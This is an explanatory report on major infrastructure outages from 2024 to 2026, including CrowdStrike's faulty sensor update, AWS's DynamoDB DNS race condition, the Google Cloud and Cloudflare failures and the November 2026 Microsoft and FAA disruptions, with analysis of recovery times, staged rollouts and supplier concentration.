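CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to version 7.11 of the sensor. That version added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. A template is a list of fields, and CrowdStrike's engineers write a rule by specifying what each field should match. When something happens on a named pipe, the sensor collects a value for each field, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares them with the rules.

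The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to look up the missing value. The rules CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April also had wildcards there. By July the flaw had been in released software for nearly five months without causing a crash.

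On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which set a specific criterion for the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the template's definition, which had 21 fields, and passed it. CrowdStrike did not test the new rules in a working sensor. It relied on the validator, a stress test from March, and the success of the earlier rules.

The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe:

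1. The interpreter had a list of 20 memory addresses, each leading to one value, and the new rule required the 21st.
2. It read the position just past the end of the list, which held an unrelated number. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read.
3. The code checked that this number was not zero, but did not check that the list had a 21st entry.
4. It then treated the number as an address and tried to read the memory there. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, that address was not valid.
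5. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows stopped the whole computer and showed a blue error screen.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes an update that provided 21 fields to a sensor that expected 20, which makes the file sound like the faulty part. But according to the full analysis, the file matched the template's definition, and the sensor's code supplied one value too few. CrowdStrike's repair is consistent with the full analysis, since it changed the code to supply 21 values.

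Either a check on the length of the list or a single test with a definite value in the last field would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike accurately blames a combination of several faults, but each was an ordinary programming or testing mistake. They were much easier to find than the alarm bug at FirstEnergy, because any Windows computer with a current sensor would have crashed soon after loading the July file.

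In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file that triggered a bug in its sensor to every copy it could reach, whereas the trigger for FirstEnergy's bug had arisen by chance in one control room. The provider of an AI model could cause a similar failure by sending out a faulty update.

### Who crashed and who did not

The file did not affect Mac or Linux computers running Falcon, or Windows computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes or had a sensor older than 7.11. The release came just after midnight in New York and just after five in the morning in London, when many office computers were off. Airports and hospitals keep computers running all night, so they were probably more exposed than ordinary offices.

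The 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they caused widespread disruption because CrowdStrike sells to organisations that run critical services. According to Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the company had only 15% of the market for security software in 2023, but its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. When a computer at an airport check-in desk crashes, it holds up everyone in the queue, whereas a home computer affects only one household. An airline may even have to cancel flights while most of its other equipment still works.

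In *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), the insurer Parametrix examined every Fortune 500 company except Microsoft, which it left out because of its part in the event, and counted 124 with disruptions. These included every airline on the list and about three-quarters of the leading healthcare companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But across the wider economy, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, according to Fortune (2024).

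By this count, most of CrowdStrike's largest customers avoided disruption. If all 124 disrupted companies were customers, they made up 42% of the 298. The figures do not show what protected the others, but Parametrix's data on technology companies suggests that Linux may have helped. These companies mostly run Linux on their cloud servers, and the outage affected them less than most industries. Of the more than 6,000 that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported an interruption on 19 July, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier outages had produced more than 1,000 reports.

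The failure of a Microsoft Azure cloud region in the central United States led to 419 reports on 18 July. This was a separate event, but the two outages happened so close together that they were easy to mistake for one.

### Hospitals and the cost

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers tried to measure the effect on American hospitals. They sent regular probes over the internet to hospitals' public-facing systems, including the connection points for exchanging health records, to see which ones stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that they found disruption at at least 759 hospitals, affecting 1,098 services. Of these, 239 dealt directly with patients, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research. The other 632 were in none of these groups.

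This method can cover hundreds of hospitals without waiting for them to report problems. But it misses computers that can't be reached from the internet, including many on wards, so it may understate the disruption. It may also overstate it, because some services fail on any day, and a probe can detect that a service has stopped but not whether CrowdStrike's file was the reason. The probes also don't measure harm to patients, which would take something like Anderson and Bell's comparison of deaths in New York during the 2003 blackout.

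At Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew. When the computers worked again, staff still had to update the electronic records.

Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, or about $43.6 million per affected company. Healthcare lost the most, at about $1.9 billion, and airlines lost about $860 million. ITWeb's *Nearly two years on the update that broke the world* reports that Delta Air Lines counted 7,000 disrupted flights of its own. The $5.4 billion figure comes from a model, and Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are expensive. But the estimate leaves out smaller companies and any losses among businesses that relied on an affected company. The worldwide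 cost was therefore probably higher, unless the model greatly overstates the losses it counts.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike's rollback worked for every computer that had not yet received the bad file. The company said in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* that these machines needed no action. The rollback usually did not help computers that had already crashed, because the file was on their disks. When one restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the file and crashed the computer again, usually before it could download the good version. Some restarted over and over, and others stopped at a recovery screen.

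The repair was simple and involved starting Windows in a limited mode that left out the sensor, then deleting the file. But TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that someone had to do this by hand on each computer, unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. If each repair took 15 minutes, the 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham would need 11,250 hours of work, or about 280 working weeks for one technician.

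Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, and the day after the outage it released a tool that ran from a USB stick to speed up repairs, SecurityWeek reported. Companies that relied on physical computers took longer to recover than those that ran their systems in the cloud, according to Parametrix. One likely reason is that technicians can often repair cloud servers remotely.

Many computers were working again within hours, but the full recovery took more than a week. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% as many CrowdStrike sensors were online on Windows computers as before the update. CrowdStrike says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the shortfall was within the usual range. But the 99% figure includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still waiting for repair could have been higher than 1%.

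### Why the file went to everyone at once

With a staged rollout, CrowdStrike could have sent the file first to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed. Stopping there would have limited the outage to 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The crashes began so soon after the file arrived that even a short wait would have exposed the problem.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, but it sent content files to everyone at once because they help the sensor recognise new kinds of attack, and a computer waiting for a file lacks that protection. Fixing flaws in other software involves the same conflict between speed and caution. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) describes technology staff in November 2026 choosing between a hurried fix, which can break the system, and careful testing, which leaves it exposed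 when attackers may exploit some flaws within days.

A rough calculation shows how much delay might be worth accepting. Suppose that one content file in 10,000 is as harmful as the July file, and that releasing it to 1% of computers first would prevent 99% of the damage. Using Parametrix's $5.4 billion, the expected saving for each file is

0.0001 × 0.99 × $5.4 billion = about $535,000.

Waiting is then worthwhile unless the attacks it lets through would cost more than this on average. The one-in-10,000 figure is only an assumption, and at one in a million the saving falls to about $5,350. If an attack is spreading quickly and the new file would block it, an hour's delay could easily cost more than the saving.

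There was no such emergency on 19 July. CrowdStrike describes the release as part of its regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The company had a fast route for urgent updates, but it had little reason to send this file through it without stages. It also did not try the file on a single computer first, which would have taken minutes.

Staging catches a fault only if the fault appears during the waiting period and on the kind of machine in the early group. If the rule had caused a crash only on a certain date in September, the file could have reached all the customers before any computer crashed.

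### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the code within weeks. On 25 July it added a check on the length of the list, and two days later it added a check that counts a template's fields when the company builds the sensor. It now also tests each template field with non-wildcard values and tests every new rule before release.

The bigger change is that CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first and then to successively larger ones. It pauses at each step to collect data and rolls the rules back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review its code, and the *Executive Summary* reports that a third-party review confirmed attackers could not exploit the bug.

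Microsoft now requires security companies in its partnership programme to release updates in stages, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In the same document, CrowdStrike states that it meets all the new requirements. Microsoft also developed quick machine recovery, which can send a repair over the internet to a computer that fails to start. This addresses the slowest part of the 2024 recovery. The feature is on by default in Windows 11 Home, but administrators decide whether to use it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which businesses are more likely to have.

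Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release of a platform that lets security products monitor and block activity from user mode. CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, but says this will "augment" its kernel-level protection. Microsoft has not banned security companies from the kernel, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes, so a fault like the one in 2024 could happen again. A security program in user mode can still hang or apply the wrong rules, although Windows should be able to contain the damage.

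### Was monoculture to blame?

Parametrix treats the outage as a lesson about shared suppliers. It recommends that insurers spread their risk across industries that depend on different providers, and cites the technology companies that run Linux as evidence that this would help. CrowdStrike's analysis has six findings, all about code, testing and release. They are well documented, but CrowdStrike was investigating itself and was unlikely to list the wide use of its software as a cause.

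Poor testing and release practice explain this outage better than monoculture does. If CrowdStrike had first tried the file on one Windows computer, that computer would have crashed and the other 8.5 million would not have. If it had tested and released the file as it did, but had half as many customers, about 4 million computers would still have crashed, and the rest would have run rival products with faults of their own.

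The term "monoculture" only loosely fits a product with 15% of its market, and more than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected, so the wide use of Windows was not enough to cause a mass failure. The damage came from concentration within particular industries. If ten airlines all use the same security product, one fault may leave passengers with no other airline to rebook with. If they use different products, each airline may still have outages as often, but passengers can rebook with the other nine.

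Using different security products within one company can make outages more or less frequent. Suppose an airline uses one product on its check-in computers and another on its crew-scheduling computers, and each product independently fails on one day in 1,000. The airline needs both sets of computers to fly, so it stops on about two days in 1,000, twice as often as with a single product. The second product helps only if each set of computers can do the other's work. The airline would then stop only when both products failed on the same day, which would happen on one day in a million.

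Concentration matters most when testing and staging miss a fault, because the number of users then determines the size of the outage. Microsoft's new platform should make a fault in any one security product less damaging, but according to IlSoftware.it, threat detection will depend increasingly on a central component of Windows. Eight companies, including CrowdStrike and several of its rivals, have announced products that will use it, and a fault in that component could affect them all.

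## How the failure of a cloud region reaches services that share it

CrowdStrike's file damaged customers' own computers, whereas a cloud region's failure usually leaves customers' software intact but cuts it off from a shared dependency, such as a database or login system. Customers can wait for the repair or move their work elsewhere, but whether moving helps depends on what the new location shares with the failed one.

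### What a region keeps separate

Providers usually divide a region into zones, each with one or more data centres. A power cut or fire should stop only one zone, and regions are far enough apart that a flood in one should not reach another. But different zones and regions can still rely on the same software.

Programs find an online service through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns the service's name into the numeric addresses of its computers. If the directory has no address for the service, nobody can reach it, even if all its computers are working. Login systems check who may use a service, and control functions start, change and shut down servers. Providers often run one set of these functions for a whole region, and sometimes for the whole world.

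Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs many of the services that support its cloud on an internal network, separate from its customers' applications. After a failure in its northern Virginia region in December 2021, AWS (2021) explained that this network carried monitoring, internal DNS, authorization and some of the functions that control servers. Customers' servers could therefore be working normally while the customers had no way to manage them.

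### How a database lost its address

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers, and many other AWS services depend on it. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) calls this AWS's most popular region.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the fault to the software that updates DynamoDB's DNS records. A program called the planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. It regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. Programs called enactors then apply the plan to the DNS records. AWS runs enactors in three zones so updates can continue if one fails.

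An enactor first checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the records one by one, and afterwards deletes plans that are much older than its own. This normally takes little time, but that night one enactor was unusually slow:

1. The slow enactor checked its plan, then met delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. The planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them to every record.
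3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind.
5. That plan was now the one in use, so the deletion removed every numeric address from the record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any enactor from applying another plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand. The failure was a race condition, like the alarm bug at FirstEnergy in 2003. AWS ran several enactors to make the system more reliable, but having more than one made the collision possible. Checking the plan's age again as part of each update would have stopped the old plan from replacing the new one.

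Engineers identified the DNS problem by 00:38 and restored all the records by 02:25. Computers keep DNS answers for a short time, so some customers could not reconnect until 02:40.

### Why servers and load balancers failed in turn

The loss of DynamoDB lasted less than three hours, but other services failed well into the next afternoon.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What failed | Main reason |
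|---|---|---|
| 23:48–02:40 | Connections to DynamoDB | Its DNS record was empty |
| 23:48–05:28 | Starting new servers | The system that manages physical servers first lost DynamoDB, then became overloaded |
| 05:28–10:36 | Network connections for many new servers | A backlog of network settings |
| 05:30–14:09 | Connections through some load balancers | Health checks removed working equipment |

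Servers that were already running kept running. AWS can start a new one only on a physical machine with a current lease, a temporary claim that AWS's management system renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

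A simplified example shows why such a system does not recover by itself. Suppose it can process 100 requests a minute, a request expires after ten minutes, and expired requests take as long to process as live ones. If 5,000 requests arrive at once, the first 1,000 succeed and the other 4,000 expire. Their senders try again, so 4,000 new requests join the queue behind 4,000 expired ones. Clearing the expired requests takes 40 minutes, and by then the new ones have expired too, so the system runs at full speed without completing any requests in time. If engineers instead empty the queue and admit 1,000 requests every ten minutes, the remaining 4,000 all succeed within 40 minutes.

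AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, its engineers limited incoming requests at 04:14 and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. By 05:28 every physical server had a lease again.

New servers could now start, but the system that sent them their network settings had a large backlog. The load balancers' health checks were testing new servers before these settings arrived. When the checks failed, the health-check system removed working equipment from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays caused it to withdraw capacity from entire zones.

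Some applications then had too little capacity for their load. As with the relays in 2003, automatic protection had removed equipment that could still have helped. Engineers turned off the automatic withdrawals at 09:36, which ended the connection errors.

Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code on demand, failed twice for different reasons. It had mostly recovered from the first failure by 02:24. After 07:04, the failed health checks caused AWS's software to shut down some of Lambda's servers, and Lambda could not get enough replacements because server launches were still impaired.

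### Why repair took longer than the fault

AWS repaired the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. Backlogs and retries account for much of the difference. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large amounts of data, couldn't use their databases until 04:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the start. Redshift's software had tried to replace servers whose login credentials had expired, and the databases stayed unavailable until they had new servers.

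Circular dependence also slows recovery, because engineers may need the failed service in order to repair it. AWS's engineers could not use key internal tools until they had restored some internal connections to DynamoDB, which they did by 01:15. Customers could not open support cases until 02:40. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system holding account information gave it invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if a request failed, but had not prepared for a request that appeared to succeed and returned an invalid response.

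A brief physical fault can also interrupt services for hours. On 15 July 2026, the supply voltage to a data centre in Google's Netherlands region dropped for three milliseconds. A utility breaker reacted, cooling then failed, and Google Cloud (2026) reports that some services were interrupted for 14 hours and 55 minutes.

### Faults that crossed regions

Most of the damage from the AWS failure stayed in northern Virginia, but some customers in other regions were also affected. Redshift customers in every region who used one common type of login could not run queries until 01:20, because Redshift looked up their user groups in northern Virginia. Some customers outside northern Virginia also could not log in to the website where they manage their AWS services.

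Google Cloud's failure on 12 June 2025 affected its regions worldwide. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a program called Service Control, which checks that each request to a Google service has permission and is within the customer's usage limits. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added new code to it region by region. But only a certain kind of policy record triggered that code, and none existed during the rollout.

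At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy record with some fields blank. Its systems copied the record to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read the blanks, so Google's customers lost a dependency they shared. This was a common-cause failure much like CrowdStrike's, because Google had released its code in stages but sent its data everywhere at once. BTW Media's *One policy every region* concludes that physical distribution does not make failures independent.

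Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in the large region in the central United States, all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. Google had not built in randomised exponential backoff, which makes each program wait longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay to spread the attempts out. The region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. According to BTW Media (2025), the incident affected more than 50 services and ended at 18:18.

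Customers heard little at first because the outage had also disabled Google's status page. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost the alarms that would have told them about the failure.

Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking malicious requests and storing copies of pages to reduce the load on the websites' servers (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The Pulse*). If Cloudflare fails, visitors may be unable to reach a website that is working normally. The outage cut people off from ChatGPT, X, Spotify and Uber (Feng, 2025, *Cloudflare’s Nov 18 Outage, Translated and Dissected*).

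Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, it sends its computers a new file listing the request traits, or features, that the model uses. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model used about 60 features and the software allowed 200, but the duplicates pushed the file over that limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's software then crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

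The same file made one version of the software unavailable and caused the older version, which kept running, to wrongly give every request a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real people. A check that looked only for error pages would have missed the wrong scores.

Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so at first some of the files generated every five minutes were good and some were bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which made engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on entirely separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too.

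The engineers replaced the bad file by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the errors began. During the outage, customers who were not already logged in could not reach Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page used Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots, Turnstile, which was also down. When the main service returned, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel until about 15:30.

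### The London power failure of 2026

On 20 October 2026, a power failure stopped one of the three zones in Google's London region. The data centre had two main power feeds, a standby supply, batteries and diesel generators. According to Google Cloud (2026), staff had disconnected one main feed for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other at 06:53.

An electronic controller should then have started the generators. But its voltage sensors were on the supply side of the open switch on feed B, where there was still power, so the controller treated feed B as usable. A backup controller ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so it protected against a broken controller but not against a mistake in the design they shared. The batteries ran out at about 07:00, and power did not return to the computers until 08:20.

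The failure cascaded to the other two zones, which still had power but ran short of capacity when work from the failed zone suddenly moved to them. Some attempts to move servers failed, and customers in the working zones also saw errors. Other systems failed because their copies were in the wrong place. Apigee X, which manages the connections between companies' software, keeps three copies of its data and needs at least two of them to run. A configuration error had put two copies in the zone that lost power, and some customers saw errors for more than seven hours.

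The design worked where the copies and spare capacity were in place. Google's Bigtable database switched customers to copies in other zones if they had paid for and set up that option, and another service began sending new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute.

Customers of the digital bank Revolut could not make card payments, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Customers of HSBC, Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland also reported problems. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales failed throughout the morning, and that a family business that sells vegetable boxes could not download its orders.

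The link to Google is clearer for some of these organisations than for others. A Revolut spokesperson attributed the bank's problems to Google Cloud. Lloyds and HSBC confirmed disruption, but their statements in Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026) do not name Google. KultureGeek's *Google Cloud* (2026) points out that simultaneous reports of trouble are not enough to show that every service failed for the same reason.

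The four outages had different causes, but in each of them recovery took much longer than fixing the original fault.

| Outage | Time to fix the original fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 40 minutes | About 7½ hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14½ hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | About 5¾ hours |
| Google Cloud London, October 2026 | 1 hour 20 minutes without power | 6 hours 8 minutes |

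### When two suppliers rely on a third

A company can buy from two suppliers and still depend on one cloud. The Google failure of June 2025 disrupted Cloudflare, OpenAI and Shopify, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Недопрацьоване оновлення спричинило семигодинний збій у Google Cloud*. A Cloudflare customer might have had no contract with Google and no reason to expect a Google failure to affect it. Staff at GitLab, which hosts software projects, recorded Cloudflare's trouble in their log of the day, *Incident Review*, as another supplier reporting an outage.

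*Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025), by the identity-checking company Persona, reports that Persona's verification service went down in the same failure. A bank that used Persona to check new customers could have lost those checks even if its own computers ran on AWS. After the London failure, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asked in ITPro how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

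A hidden dependency can remove most of the value of a backup. Suppose a bank's main and backup suppliers are each down on about two days in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are down on about four days in a million. Now suppose half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud they share. Both are then down on about one day in 1,000, 250 times as often. Each supplier's own outage record looks the same in either case, so the bank cannot discover the problem by comparing their reliability and has to ask what each one runs on.

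### Whether a second region or provider helps

InfoQ reports that the AWS failure set off a debate about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. How much either option would help depends on the kind of failure a customer wants to survive.

Using several zones protects against the loss of one data centre, if the remaining zones have room for its work. A company that needs 100 servers can pay for 150 and put 50 in each of three zones, so that any two zones can carry the full load. The cheaper plan is to run 100 and start more in an emergency, but in London many customers tried this at once and some found no capacity. Using several zones would not have protected against the DynamoDB failure, because all the zones in northern Virginia used the same DNS record.

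A second region would have helped with both of these failures. Google found no effects of the power cut outside London, and AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. The company with 100 servers' worth of work needs 200 servers, 100 in each of two regions, to survive losing either region. It also has to prepare login systems, network connections and data in advance. London is Google's only cloud region in the UK, according to Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026), so a company that must keep its data in the UK has no second Google region to use.

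Copies in another region can also be out of date. If a bank takes 100 payments a second and the copy is 30 seconds behind, switching to it could leave 3,000 payments missing. The bank can avoid this by confirming a payment only when both regions have recorded it, but then every payment takes longer, and a broken link between the regions can stop payments.

Using two regions of the same provider gave little protection against Google's failure in June 2025, because both received the faulty record. A second provider would have helped, but it is the most expensive option, since staff have to learn two sets of tools, make the software work with both and keep the data synchronized. It gives no protection if the customer sends the same faulty update to both clouds, or if visitors reach both through Cloudflare and Cloudflare fails. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told AFP that only three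 providers can handle the amounts of data that large UK businesses need. If the three were of equal size and one failed, moving all its work evenly to the other two would raise the load on each by half. This problem has already occurred on a small scale between zones in London.

For most organisations, a tested second region is probably a better use of money than a complete copy on another cloud. A bank could still keep one essential function, such as card payments, ready to run with a second provider. It should also keep its monitoring and its way of contacting customers outside the cloud being monitored, because Google's failure in June 2025 disabled both the service and its status page.

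Providers can reduce the risk for everyone who shares their systems. AWS turned off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. Google promised to roll out changes to worldwide data gradually and to let Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. Failing open makes an outage less likely but also lets some requests through unchecked.

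### What the EU and UK require of suppliers to finance

Regulators can find out how many banks depend on the same supplier because, under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. Three EU financial authorities used these registers to choose the suppliers they consider critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the list on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025) reports that the list names 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that each company has a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities.

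The UK's rules for critical third parties began to apply to AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four companies must follow rules on governance, risk management and their own supply chains, and must be able to identify, manage and recover from disruption to their services to the financial sector. Regulators can demand information, assess how well a supplier would withstand an incident and require it to correct problems. They asked Google for information after the London failure, which came three months after the rules took effect. British and EU regulators had signed an agreement in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports.

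These rules do not reduce the number of banks that rely on each provider, and banks still need plans for working without a provider. The rules also do not yet cover every supplier that banks may come to share. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The July list consists of cloud and technology companies and omits specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

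## Whether the outages of November 2026 had a shared cause

Seven large organisations had outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, about three weeks after the power failure in Google's London region. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, and another explanation spread, that AI models were finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them. If so, the rush was a shared cause of otherwise separate failures. The failures may instead have been unrelated and fallen in the same week by chance.

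Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected the causes that had become public by 18 November.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft 365 | Email and some related services | An old bug that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radio and radar links for US air traffic control | A new router flooded the network |
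| 13 Nov | Workday | Payroll and staff software | A backup site wrote to live databases |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Pilots' messages and aircraft weight data | No details |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Some online banking and payments | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | A patch for security flaws |
| 17 Nov | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |

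Hochstein also lists the AI developer Anthropic and the hotel company Marriott, but found no cause for either.

### Microsoft's three-month-old bug

Microsoft 365 users connect through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft began updating these servers with a fix that contained a bug. Under certain loads, too many tasks queued for the same internal resource and the server stopped responding. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft's load tests missed the bug because they used computers with fewer processor cores, and the bug was worse on newer machines with more cores. The fix reached the whole world over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble, so the staged rollout did not expose the bug either.

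Two other things had changed by 12 November. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that at 01:07 UTC an automated system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, while El Cronista's summary of the full report attributes it to maintenance. With 14% of the servers missing, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic, even before the Teams traffic arrived.

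About 15 hours after the Teams move, during peak hours in the United States, servers began to fail. Microsoft's systems moved users from the failed servers to working ones, as they do after any breakdown. But the working servers had the same bug, and the extra load made them more likely to trigger it. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes a statement by Microsoft's Charles Lamanna that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. If the remaining fifth had taken all the traffic, each server would have carried five times its usual share.

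This was a common-cause fault that spread as a cascade. A gateway with two different kinds of server might have kept half its servers working, though those would still have needed capacity for the extra traffic. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them.

Engineers first had to work out whether they faced a shortage of servers or a surge in traffic, and took until 19:20 UTC to establish that it was a shortage. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change from July, so the engineers wrote a new update. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Waiting traffic then overwhelmed many of the servers that came back. Microsoft recorded active disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises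 for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and found no permanently lost business email. Microsoft now plans to make each failure zone smaller and change how Teams traffic moves after a fault, Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports.

### How one router disturbed air traffic control

The FAA's network, operated by the contractor L3Harris, carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and the centres that direct aircraft. Much of the equipment dates from the time of copper telephone lines, and new routers made by Juniper translate its signals for modern networks. L3Harris was installing one of these routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, because the telephone company was about to discontinue the copper line there.

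A technician tried to install a router on 21 October and failed. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the new fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that, as FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, the technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that the router's multicast setting, which sends one message to many recipients, was on by default although the site did not need it.

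The network received about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Older equipment became unstable, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which mainly direct aircraft at high altitude. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then turned off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

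Press accounts disagree on some of the basic facts, partly because they measure different things:

- **Start time.** The FAA puts the start of the technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave 3:36, and the order to stop departures came at about 3:54, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Flights resumed at 8:15.
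- **Cancellations.** The FAA counted about 12,462 on 13 November, and the tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132. The FAA attributes 9,082 of its total to major airlines, so FlightAware probably missed many smaller operators. Neither count separates flights that the ground stop cancelled from those that airlines would have cancelled anyway.
- **Number of sites.** On 15 November the FAA named both El Dorado and Amarillo, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier, as possible sources. Bedford's explanation in December centred on El Dorado. The Texas router also misbehaved, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, but its part in the flood is still unclear.

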